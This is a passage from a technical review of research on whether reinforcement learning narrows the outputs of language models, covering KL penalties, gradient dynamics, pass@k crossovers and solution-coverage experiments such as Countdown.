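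Other researchers blame the type of KL penalty. The usual one, reverse KL, averages over the trained model's own responses, while forward KL averages over the starting model's. Reverse KL has a reputation for concentrating on a single mode, or peak, of a distribution. *Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes the loss of varied solutions to this behaviour, and Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also describe reverse KL as mode-seeking. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the reputation comes from fitting overly simple distributions, such as a single bell curve to data with two peaks. They argue that a language model is flexible enough to match both peaks, so the result depends on the distribution that the rewards, β and the starting model jointly define.

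Their reply is right about equal rewards, because both penalties then preserve the starting ratio. When rewards differ, the choice of penalty can matter a good deal. Under forward KL, the optimum is βπ_ref(*y*)/(Λ − *R*(*y*)), where Λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. At β = 0.02, the two answers that earn 1.0 and 0.9 get shares of about 91% and 9%, compared with 99.3% and 0.7% under reverse KL.

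The remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), gives rare good answers just enough extra reward to cancel the head start of common ones. Among the answers above a quality threshold, the algorithm picks the one with the highest starting probability as an anchor, *z*. Every answer above the threshold then earns:

$$\bar R(y)=R(z)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

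In the opening example, the rarer correct answer would earn 1.022 instead of 1 at β = 0.02, and each answer would end up with a probability of one half. The method doesn't need a judge to decide which responses share an idea, so it evens out the probabilities of responses rather than ideas. An idea with a hundred good wordings would therefore get a hundred times the probability of an idea with only one.

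GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on requests for creative answers. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on real chat prompts using a reward model, then counted its distinct answers to prompts from *NoveltyBench*. GRPO and RLOO in the table are ordinary RL algorithms.

| Training | Reward in training | Distinct answers per prompt | Wording (EAD) | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 10.94 | 4.01 | 0.413 | 0.220 |
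| GRPO | 14.80 | 3.96 | 0.497 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 3.88 | 0.514 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 4.14 | 0.543 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 4.62 | 0.568 | 0.193 |

The forward version of MARA looks useful, but the reverse version made little difference. More surprisingly, ordinary RL with graded rewards raised the reward a lot but hardly changed the number of distinct answers (these counts have standard errors of about 0.25). The theory describes training that reaches the optimum, and these runs probably stopped well short of it.

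On two drug-design tasks, MARA found about 4 to 12% more high-scoring molecules than a standard algorithm. Its molecules fell into about as many structurally different families as the standard algorithm's did.

Their simplest experiment is the hardest to reconcile with their theory. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for each. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up giving only one of the two numbers. Most of those runs settled on 1, which the model had favoured from the start. If it had favoured 1 very heavily, the optimum could account for those runs, but not for any that settled on 2. Something other than the optimum must have caused much of the collapse. The remedy, MARA, still worked, and many runs with it ended with the two numbers about equally common.

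### How the leader pulls ahead

A KL penalty determines which mix of correct answers is best. Without one, any mix of equally rewarded correct answers is optimal, so the final mix depends entirely on the path that training takes.

The simplest model of that path is a softmax policy, which stores a score, called a logit, for each answer. The probability of answer *i* is exp(*z*ᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(*z*) over all answers. Ordinary gradient ascent on the expected reward changes each logit at the rate

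$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=p_i\,(R_i-\bar R)$$

where *R̄* is the model's current average reward. The difference *R*ᵢ − *R̄* is called the advantage. In the opening example the average reward is 0.4, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.6. But training pushes the first answer's logit up at 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and the second's at only 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The model gives the first answer three times as often, so three times as many samples reinforce it. Its lead grows, which makes the next push even more unequal.

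This effect comes from the update rule rather than the reward. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary policy gradient with natural policy gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change rather than the logits. Measuring steps this way cancels the factor *p*ᵢ, so both correct answers get the same push, 0.6, and their ratio stays at three to one. The table shows both rules over the course of training, with all the wrong answers treated as one option.

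| Share of answers that are correct | Ordinary gradient: first and second answer | Natural gradient: first and second answer |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (start) | 0.30 and 0.10 | 0.30 and 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.80 and 0.10 | 0.68 and 0.23 |
| 99% | 0.95 and 0.04 | 0.74 and 0.25 |

Until accuracy reaches 90%, the ordinary rule takes probability from wrong answers and gives nearly all of it to the more likely correct answer. The gap between the two correct answers is even wider if there are many wrong answers and each is rare. In that case, the correct answers have probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.02 when accuracy reaches 90%.

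In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) use the same equation to argue that collapse onto one outcome is inevitable, even with equal rewards and perfect exploration, and that entropy bonuses and KL penalties can only soften it. The feedback loop they describe is real, but their conclusion goes too far. Natural gradient maximises the same expected reward and doesn't change the ratio, so expected reward can't be the whole cause. A KL penalty also changes the equation by adding a pull back towards the starting ratio. The strength of that pull depends on β, and with a tiny β it may be too weak to matter before training stops.

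The argument for exponential growth also assumes that the advantage stays roughly constant. As the model improves, the average reward approaches 1 and the advantage of every correct answer approaches zero. The most likely correct answer therefore gains probability more and more slowly, and would stop gaining if no wrong answers were left.

Unlike a table of independent logits, a real language model builds answers from tokens and uses the same parameters for all of them, so reinforcing one solution also raises the probability of similar ones. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and computes each answer's advantage by comparing its reward with the group's average. Idealised models of GRPO disagree about whether it favours one correct answer over another. In a simulation with three correct answers, *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) found that the probability eventually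 concentrated on whichever correct answer the policy had initially preferred. In the model used in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026), GRPO preserves the ratios between correct answers, while STaR, a method that fine-tunes a model on its own correct solutions, concentrates probability on one of them. A proof about a softmax table can show that collapse is possible, but measuring how strong the effect is in a language model requires experiments.

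### Answers that nobody draws

The equations so far assume that training sees every answer in proportion to its probability. Real training samples a small group of answers, and a correct answer that isn't in the group gets no reinforcement. In groups of eight, an answer with probability 0.1 is missing 43% of the time, while one with probability 0.3 is missing only 6% of the time. A correct answer with probability 0.001 would appear in about one group in 125. When it appears, its reinforcement is large relative to its probability, so these chance differences would average out over enough groups, but training visits each prompt a limited number of times.

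*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives two reasons for lost diversity. The first, "selection bias", is that training is less likely to reinforce a correct answer that starts with a low probability. The second, "reinforcement bias", is that an answer's probability grows in proportion to its starting probability, even when training covers every correct answer. Only selection bias can make a rare correct answer rarer relative to a common one, because proportional growth keeps the ratio between them the same. For example, if two correct answers start with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, proportional growth could raise them to 0.75 and 0.25, but the first would still be three times as likely as the second.

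*Rate or Fate?* (2026) compares the randomness of small groups to genetic drift. In a small population, a gene variant with no effect on survival can still spread to everybody or die out by chance. In the standard model of drift, such a variant has a 75% chance of spreading to everybody if it starts with 75% of the population. The random fluctuations in GRPO shrink roughly with the square root of the group size, so quadrupling the group size would roughly halve them. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* similarly models GRPO as preserving the ratio between correct answers on average but doing nothing to restore it after a chance change.

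Drift is a good explanation for why, in the experiment with 1 and 2, most but not all runs settled on the number the model already preferred. A steady push towards the more common answer would have produced the same result every time. In practice both effects probably operate, since a rare answer that becomes more common by luck then gets the larger push.

### Dividing the reward by the probability

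Sinha and colleagues propose to remove the leader's advantage by dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability. They call this inverse probability scaling. The logits then change at the rate

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=R_i-p_i\sum_k R_k$$

In the opening example, the rewards sum to 2, so the first answer's push becomes 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and the second's becomes 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The rarer answer now gains faster, until both answers have a probability of one half. In general, each outcome ends up with a probability proportional to its reward.

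They built this into GRPO and tested it on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with several valid solutions, using the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. A program checked each proposal and gave it 1 or 0. The score is the share of all valid solutions that appeared in samples from the trained model.

| Puzzle | GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Cause-and-effect diagrams that fit some observations | 16.0% | 43.9% |
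| Block structures that match a view from above | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical expressions that fit some data | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These gains are large, but the comparison has no figures for the model before RL, so it doesn't show that GRPO had lost solutions. The results also depend on the settings. On the cause-and-effect puzzles, groups of four reached only 17.6%, barely better than ordinary GRPO, and the 43.9% came from the best of fifteen combinations of settings the researchers tried.

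I would be more cautious about their drug-design results. On one task, the standard algorithm found about one good molecule and the new method found 1,478. In this comparison, the standard algorithm hadn't found a hundred good molecules after 5,000 evaluations. When GX-Chen and colleagues ran the same algorithm on a task with the same name, it had found a hundred after about 1,400. Differences in set-up may explain the discrepancy, but the baseline looks unusually weak.

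In a further experiment, the researchers put two equally rewarded goals on a grid, with 35 routes to one and 7 to the other. A policy trained with GRPO reached both goals early in training but later went almost exclusively to the one with more routes. By analogy, an idea that a model can word in many ways might have a similar advantage over an idea with only a few natural wordings.

The method is harder to apply to open-ended writing, because estimating how common an outcome is requires grouping responses that count as the same outcome. A program can do this exactly on HypoSpace, but for stories or metaphors it would need one of the disputable grouping rules that studies of diversity depend on. Making each outcome's probability proportional to its reward also works much better with pass-or-fail scoring than with graded scoring. If one excellent answer earned a reward of 1 and a hundred mediocre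 answers earned 0.1 each, the mediocre ones would together get 91% of the probability.

### Falling token entropy

Cui and colleagues studied a related change on a larger scale. They applied RLVR to 11 base models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, using maths and programming problems and no KL penalty. Token entropy dropped sharply at the start and kept falling towards zero. On average, 73% of the fall and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. A simple curve fitted the relation between performance *R* and entropy *H*:

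$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

When entropy reaches zero, the curve predicts a performance ceiling of *b* − *a*. Cui and colleagues caution that this relation may not be universal, since researchers who used other models, or training data that the model had not generated itself, saw different patterns.

They explain the fall with a formula for a softmax policy trained by ordinary policy gradient. With a learning rate η and advantage *A*, the change in entropy after one step is approximately

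$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log p,\;p\,A\big)$$

Entropy falls when the answers that do well are mostly ones the model was already likely to give. Reinforcing a rare answer that does well tends to raise entropy. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained with each complete response treated as one choice, the covariance between how likely a response was and how well it did closely followed the decline in entropy and stayed positive throughout.

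Their result is strong evidence that RLVR can make a model more certain, but it doesn't measure the number of ideas. In the opening example, the most likely option is a wrong answer, so the covariance is negative and entropy rises at first. One step with η = 1 raises entropy from 0.90 to 0.96, while the ratio of the first correct answer's probability to the second's grows from 3 to about 3.4. Entropy later falls as the wrong answers disappear, and it would fall even if the ratio between the correct answers stayed the same.

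Averaging entropy over tokens can also misrepresent how many ideas a model has. Suppose a model writes solutions of 200 tokens and is certain about every token except one, where it is equally likely to begin either of two methods. Its average token entropy is 0.003, yet it has two equally common ideas. A second model that chose evenly between two synonyms at every token would have an average entropy of 0.69 and might have a single idea. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found that words that guide or connect steps of reasoning, such as "first", "because" and "however", tend to have high entropy. Some of those words begin a new line of argument, but others could be replaced without changing the solution.

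### Graded rewards and pass-or-fail rewards

The accounts differ most clearly in what they predict for RLHF and for RLVR.

| Account | RLHF, with graded rewards | RLVR, with pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| Optimum under a KL penalty | The best-rated answers take over, especially with a small β | Correct answers keep their starting ratios |
| Ordinary softmax update | Common answers get an extra push and may at first outpace better but rarer ones | The most common correct answer pulls ahead |
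| Finite sampling | Training misses many rare answers, including good ones | Repeated runs may settle on different correct answers |

In RLHF, the optimal policy should favour some answers over others even if the model starts out equally likely to give each one. Kirk and Mediratta's finding that RLHF reduced variety after SFT fits this, as does the experiment by Si and colleagues, in which two common ideas came to dominate under a graded reward. Neither result rules out the softmax account, because the ideas that came to dominate may already have been more likely before training. GX-Chen and colleagues' results on creative requests count against a simple version of either account, since the reward rose substantially without a clear fall in the number of distinct answers. Graded rewards also reflect human preferences. If raters prefer familiar text, ideas that were already common will often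 get the highest ratings.

For RLVR, the optimum can explain why wrong answers disappear, but not why correct answers become increasingly unbalanced. The experiment with 1 and 2 shows that this imbalance can still develop, at least when a model trains on a single prompt. Karouzos and colleagues' results for models trained on many prompts are less clear, because their measures gave different estimates of how much variety the correct programs had lost.

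Repeating the same RLVR run with different random seeds would help distinguish between the two remaining explanations. If the softmax update were responsible, the answer that was most common before training should win nearly every time, and larger groups wouldn't help much. If drift were responsible, the winning answer should vary between runs, and larger groups should slow the loss of diversity.

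The two kinds of RL can overlap, because a developer can combine a correctness check with other rewards. If correct solutions earned an extra 0.1 for being short, a short correct solution would have a higher reward than a long one, and at β = 0.02 the factor of 148 would apply to them too.

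## Do RL-trained models solve fewer problems when given many attempts?

A program can check the answer to a maths problem far more easily than it can tell whether two solutions share an idea. Much of the argument about RLVR therefore rests on pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers to a problem is correct, averaged over all the problems in a test. To estimate it, researchers sample *n* answers to each problem and count the correct ones, *c*. The estimate for one problem is the share of all possible sets of *k* answers that contain at least one correct answer:

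$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If two of ten answers are correct, 56 of the 120 possible sets of three contain only wrong answers, so pass@3 is 64/120, or 0.53.

Suppose a test has ten problems. Before RL, a model solves each of them in 10% of attempts. After RL, it solves six of them in 90% of attempts and never solves the other four.

| Attempts per problem | Before RL | After RL |
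|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 54% |
| 5 | 41% | 60% |
| 9 | 61% | 60% |
| 50 | over 99% | 60% |

RL made the model more than five times as accurate on the first attempt, but the version from before RL solves more problems when both get nine or more attempts at each one. Researchers call this reversal a crossover.

A crossover is only indirect evidence of lost diversity. People infer the loss because further attempts help only if they differ from the ones that failed. But if a model solves a problem with probability *p* and its attempts are independent, pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which depends only on *p* and *k*. A model that solves a problem half the time by one method therefore scores the same as a model that solves it half the time by twenty. A crossover shows that RL lowered the model's chance of solving some problems while raising its average accuracy.

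### The base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) drew wide attention to crossovers with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with versions that other developers had trained with GRPO on maths problems, rewarding only correct answers. On all six maths benchmarks, the RL-trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a benchmark that includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts.

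They also tested two RL-trained models known for strong results on AIME 2024, a competition for American school students. One began almost 30 points ahead of its base model but lost the lead as the number of attempts grew. Programming and image problems gave similar results, although the starting models for those had already been fine-tuned. Six RL algorithms performed similarly. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already produce but doesn't teach it new kinds of reasoning, and that it can narrow the range of problems the model can solve. They found that training a model to imitate a stronger one could widen that range. Their paper was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference.

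*The Invisible Leash?* extends the comparison to many more attempts, between 1,024 and 16,384 per problem depending on the task. Wu and colleagues sorted problems by whether the starting model, the RL-trained model, both or neither ever solved them.

| RL-trained model | Both solved | Only the RL model solved | Only the starting model solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B (version 2) | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
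| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo 2 1B (maths only) | 761 | 83 | 104 |

The paper describes these as counts of correct solutions, but it treats all solutions with the same verified answer as one. The maths counts for each language model add up to 1,547, the number of problems in the six maths benchmarks. So these are also counts of problems solved, and a problem could stay in the first column even if the model lost nine of its ten methods for solving it.

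In every row, RL lost more problems than it gained. ProRL's imbalance is far too large to be chance, but a split of 16 to 23 could easily be, since a problem that either model solves once in several thousand attempts may end up in any column. Even ProRL lost only about 7% of the problems its starting model had solved.

Wu and colleagues also trained two copies of the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems, one with SFT and one with an RL algorithm called DAPO. The table shows pass@256.

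| Benchmark | Base model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 96.4% | 99.0% | 95.2% |
| Minerva | 63.2% | 66.9% | 55.1% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.2% | 81.8% | 72.9% |
| AMC 2023 | 100% | 100% | 92.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 50.0% | 63.3% | 56.7% |

RL reduced the number of solvable problems on the first four benchmarks and increased it on the two AIME exams, by one and two problems out of 30, respectively. The paper takes the contrast with SFT as evidence that the loss comes from the RL objective itself. But SFT gave the model worked solutions to learn from, while the RL model had only its own attempts, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the objective from that of the extra information.

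In another of their runs, the model solved fewer problems the longer it was trained. On OlympiadBench, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's pass@256 fell from 88.0% before RL to 86.8% after 60 steps and 79.7% after 300. With 256 attempts per problem, the 300-step model solved five problems that the original model had not, but failed on 61 that the original had solved.

RL training can raise a model's token entropy while making its final answers less varied. In DAPO-32B, an RL-trained version of Qwen2.5-32B, average token entropy rose from 0.18 to 0.29, while the entropy of the final answers fell from 1.61 to 0.61, roughly from five equally common answers per problem to fewer than two. ProRL followed the same pattern, but in the AceReason and Skywork models both kinds of entropy fell. Some of DAPO-32B's fall in answer entropy must come from fewer mistakes, because a typical maths problem has one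 correct answer and the model's accuracy rose from 43% to 61% over the same training. We can't tell from answer entropy alone whether the model also lost any good approaches.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A base model given a thousand attempts may reach a correct answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time.

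In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the written reasoning were correct. They call this measure CoT-Pass@K, after "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out before answering. The formula is the same as for pass@k, except that *c* is the number of attempts that pass both checks. Another language model, with 8 billion parameters, judged each piece of reasoning several times.

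On ordinary pass@k, the base model, Qwen2.5-32B, caught up with the RL model, DAPO-32B, as before. On CoT-Pass@K, the RL model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The difference was smaller on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, because the base model could reason its way to most of those answers given enough attempts. RL brought no improvement on Minerva, possibly because DAPO-32B was trained only on maths problems with whole-number answers.

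This is a serious objection to crossovers on AIME, but it relies on a language model as judge, which might accept an RL-trained model's tidy reasoning more readily than a base model's rambling, even when both are sound. Wen and colleagues reduced that risk by reading some of the disputed cases themselves, and they agreed with the judge's rejections. Yue and colleagues had also checked reasoning by hand. Among school maths problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, they found valid reasoning at least once for 24 of the base model's 25 and 23 of the RL model's 25. On similarly hard AIME problems, they found it for five of the base model's six and four of the RL model's six. Lucky guesses can't explain the school maths result, but the AIME sample is too small to support a conclusion.

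Programming is a better test because a program is very unlikely to pass a set of unit tests by luck. Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron 7B stayed ahead of its starting model with as many as 1,024 attempts on most versions of LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems. Skywork-OR1 also stayed ahead of its starting model on the version they tested. Yue's team found crossovers on code in different models, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other, but those from Wen and colleagues show that RLVR doesn't always produce a crossover.

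### Does longer training find new solutions?

Another objection is that most of the RL runs were too short and too narrow. ProRL, a 2025 project by Liu and colleagues, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer on a mixture of tasks, with a KL penalty and periodic resets of the penalty's reference model. Liu and colleagues argued that prolonged RL expands what a model can solve. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu's team reported new patterns of reasoning but also acknowledged a loss in pass@k.

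The Invisible Leash team included four of ProRL's eight authors, and its results support both halves of that report. ProRL learned to solve some puzzles that its starting model almost never solved, including certain graph-colouring and dice problems. Wu and colleagues suggest that the starting model already had the necessary pieces, or got the answer format wrong, and that RL fixed this. That would still be a practical gain. Across all tasks, however, the second version of ProRL stopped solving between three and four problems for each new one it solved.

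### Which crossovers are real?

In September 2026, Yang re-examined the evidence in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, asking whether the crossovers were statistically sound. Researchers had usually plotted two curves and looked for where they crossed. But neighbouring points on a pass@k curve come from the same samples, so if one is too low by chance, the next probably is too. Separate error bars at each *k* therefore can't show that the difference between the curves really changes sign.

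Yang's method starts from the difference between the two models on each problem. It gives each problem a random weight, keeps that weight the same at all values of *k*, and repeats this 4,000 times to find a band that should contain the entire true curve 95% of the time. It counts a crossover as real only if the RL model is clearly ahead at some number of attempts and clearly behind at a larger one.

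Of nine public RL-trained models tested at ordinary limits on response length, only one showed a statistically significant loss at many attempts, and it was no longer significant after a correction for running several tests. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine, including that one. All four models' curves visibly crossed those of their base models, between 25 and 74 attempts, but the one significant loss only barely passed the test. The crossovers may still be real, because the test could easily miss a loss. For ProRL at one common length limit, it had only a 21% chance of detecting a loss of the size that Yang estimated, and would have needed about 8,000 problems instead of 1,000 to reach 80%.

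The length limit matters because a response that gets cut off is usually scored as wrong. DeepScaleR, another 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with RL, showed no crossover with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, an unconvincing one at 16,000 and a statistically supported one at 32,000. At the lowest limit, 31% of the starting model's responses were cut off, compared with 12% of DeepScaleR's. Much of the apparent improvement in reasoning after RL came from finishing responses within the limit.

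Yang then collected 1,060 competition problems, removed any that overlapped with DeepScaleR's training data, set the limit at 32,000 tokens and sampled 128 answers per problem from each model. The first two columns of the table show the RL model's lead in percentage points. The last column is calculated from the reported lead at 128 attempts and the number of problems lost.

| RL-trained model | Lead with 1 attempt | Lead with 128 attempts | Problems lost | Problems gained |
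|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | 33 | 12 |
| ProRL 1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | 33 | 11 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | 14 | 22 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | 22 | 21 |

Both small models had real crossovers, between about 11 and 63 attempts, but neither of the larger models did. Four models are too few to tell whether size or something in the training made the difference.

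### A few lost problems

The 33 lost problems, which Yang calls "locked," are 3.1% of the test. The starting model solved each of them at least once in 128 attempts, but the RL model never did. Locked problems made up about 2 or 3% of the problems in the other crossovers that the paper examines, including visible ones that failed the statistical test. Removing the locked problems makes every crossover disappear.

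Part of that result is true by definition. With all 128 attempts, a model's score is the share of problems it solved at least once, so removing every problem that only the starting model solved must leave the RL model level or ahead. The empirical finding is that there are few such problems. As a control, Yang removed an equal number of the hardest problems without looking at how the RL model had done on them. The crossovers remained for DeepScaleR and ProRL, but the visible crossover disappeared for Skywork and one of the models Yang trained. For those two, the control can't show that the locked problems in particular were responsible.

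After RL training, DeepScaleR and ProRL failed to solve some hard problems in 128 attempts but solved most of the others more often. Their starting model solved 27 problems exactly once in 128 attempts. DeepScaleR never solved 59% of these and ProRL never solved 44%, but on the rest, their typical success rate was seven times the starting model's. Some of these apparent losses must be due to chance, because a problem with a true success rate of 1 in 128 will go unsolved in 128 attempts 37% of the time. In an earlier test of ProRL with 22 locked problems, Yang drew 4,352 answers to each, nearly half of them without the top-p cut-off that excludes rare tokens. ProRL still solved nine of the problems, though rarely, and never solved the other thirteen.

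RL can make a model better at one problem and worse at another that was equally difficult for it. The starting model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL training, it solved one 105 times and the other zero times. Uneven changes like this can lower pass@k even if average accuracy stays the same. For example, a model that solves each problem in 1% of attempts has a pass@256 of 92%. If training doubles that rate on half the problems and reduces it to zero on the rest, average accuracy is still 1%, but pass@256 falls to about 50%.

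On the locked problems, the RL models nearly always finished their reasoning and gave a properly formatted answer. A single wrong answer accounted for 51% to 58% of responses, compared with 32% on other problems of similar difficulty. In half the cases, it was also the starting model's most common wrong answer. On one geometry problem, an RL model identified the overlapping regions that a correct solution has to account for, then rejected the idea and gave 89/125 instead of the correct 179/250 in 125 of 128 attempts. Yang had ProRL continue from the beginning of a correct solution. Given the first 128 tokens, it never reached the right answer, and given the first 4,096, it did so in only 17% of attempts.

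DeepScaleR hadn't trained on these problems, so its RL must have made them harder indirectly, through what it learned from other problems. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) describe how this could happen in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*. A model uses the same parameters for all problems, so reinforcing a solution to one can make correct solutions to others less likely. During their RL runs, correct solutions that the base model had written to other problems became less and less likely. Average pass@256 on four maths benchmarks fell below the base model's after about 300 steps, and checkpoints where this effect was stronger tended to have larger falls in pass@128. The evidence is a correlation, but it fits the uneven losses that Yang found.

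To compare RL with SFT, Yang trained five versions of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, four with GRPO and one with SFT, and tested them on 3,000 new problems, with up to 4,096 attempts at the hard ones. The GRPO models fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and had solved 10 to 17 fewer problems by 4,096. Only one of the four crossovers met the strict test, and no single model's deficit at 4,096 attempts was statistically clear. The SFT model solved more problems than the base model at every number of attempts and led by 24 at the end, though its gain with one attempt was only about half that of the GRPO models.

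In a separate test with 256 attempts per problem, the base model gave an average of 18.2 different final answers, the SFT model 8.6, and the GRPO models about four. Pass@k reveals little about this loss of variety. GRPO removed more than three quarters of the different answers, nearly all of which must have been wrong, but lowered the share of problems solved by well under one percentage point.

The crossovers therefore reflect losses on a small share of problems. In these experiments RL didn't make hard problems harder in general, and claims that it shrinks a model's overall reasoning ability are too strong. But pass@k doesn't show whether RL reduced the number of ideas the model has for the other 97% of problems. If a model went from five ways of solving each of them to one, its pass@k wouldn't fall as long as it used that one way often enough. Detecting such a loss requires counting the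 different solutions to each problem.

### The same fall during SFT

Pass@k can fall without RL. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 0.5B, on ten passes through 30,000 worked maths solutions. As in *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, first-attempt accuracy kept improving, but pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early and then declined.

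The researchers sampled 100 solutions to each school maths problem from successive checkpoints of the Gemma model. With more SFT, the solutions contained fewer different final answers and fewer different sequences of arithmetic operations, and their embeddings became more similar. Counting these sequences comes closer to counting methods than pass@k does, but it includes wrong solutions and would treat the same operations in a different order as a different method.

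Their remedy was to average the parameters of the first checkpoint, *w*₀, with those of a later one, *wₜ*:

$$w = \tfrac{1}{2}w_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}w_t$$

The averaged model recovered almost all of the lost pass@k, and its first-attempt accuracy was at least as good as the later checkpoint's. Raising the temperature didn't achieve this, because it made the answers more varied but also led to more mistakes. When Dang and colleagues continued training with RL, the averaged model also reached higher accuracy with less data than either the early or the late checkpoint. In some runs that started from ordinary SFT checkpoints, pass@k at larger *k* kept falling during RL.

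These results don't necessarily contradict the experiments in which SFT models stayed ahead of the base model, because the comparisons differ. Dang's team compared later SFT checkpoints with earlier ones, whereas Yang and Wu's team compared a finished SFT model with the model before any SFT. A model can learn to solve many problems early in SFT, lose the ability to solve some of them later, and still solve more than it did before SFT. The amount and kind of data also matter. When researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model for five passes on 114,000 varied examples written by DeepSeek-R1, pass@k on AIME 2024 eventually rose more slowly but never fell.

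## Do RL-trained models find fewer solutions to the same problem?

The cleanest test of whether RL narrows a model uses problems with several correct solutions that a program can list in full. A program can also decide whether two answers are the same, so a reworded solution doesn't count as new and nobody has to choose a similarity threshold. With the full list, researchers can also count the solutions the model missed.

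Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, used Countdown, a puzzle that gives three or four numbers and a target. The player has to reach the target by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, using each number exactly once. If the numbers are 4, 5, 7 and 9 and the target is 24, the solutions include:

- 4 × 7 + 5 − 9
- 4 × 9 − 5 − 7
- 7 × (9 − 5) − 4

The researchers wrote a solver that lists every valid solution to a puzzle, counting solutions as the same if they differ only in the order or grouping of additions and multiplications. A second solver, which shared no code with the first, produced the same lists for 500 puzzles. Solution coverage is the share of these solutions that appear in 320 samples, averaged over the puzzles.

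Zhou and Li followed two RL runs. In one, they trained the base model Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, a standard RL algorithm, and tested it on 150 new puzzles. For the other, they tested public checkpoints of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which another developer had trained with GRPO, on 135 puzzles.

| Checkpoint | Correct on one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, before training | 0.1% | 22.8% | 0.097 |
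| PPO, step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 0.337 |
| PPO, step 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 0.152 |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 0.111 |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1% | 75.0% | 0.467 |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9% | 62.1% | 0.268 |

Between steps 50 and 275 of the PPO run, the average number of correct answers in a set of 320 samples rose from about 16 to about 91, but coverage of the possible solutions fell by two thirds. The paper's text gives the rise in accuracy as fiftyfold, but its own table shows that it was between five- and sixfold.

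Part of the fall came from puzzles that the model stopped solving. It solved 91 puzzles at step 50, but at step 275 it solved only 58 of those and no new ones. On those 58, accuracy rose from 12% to 74%, but coverage still fell by about half, from 0.564 to 0.286, which pass@k can't detect.

### Which model counts as "before"?

The PPO comparison starts at step 50, when the model had already had some RL. Before RL, the model covered only 0.097 of the solutions, because fewer than 3% of its responses had a valid format. By the end of training, coverage was slightly higher, at 0.111. RL first taught the model to answer in a valid format, which let it produce many more of the solutions, and then concentrated its answers on a few of them.

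Step 50 is still a reasonable baseline if the untrained model could already find many solutions but mostly failed to present them properly. Another experiment gives some support for this. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct without RL on one worked solution per training puzzle. The resulting model had an accuracy of 12.0% and a coverage of 0.471, almost the same as the GRPO run at step 25 (12.1% and 0.467). The two training methods therefore produced about the same variety, and further RL then removed much of it.

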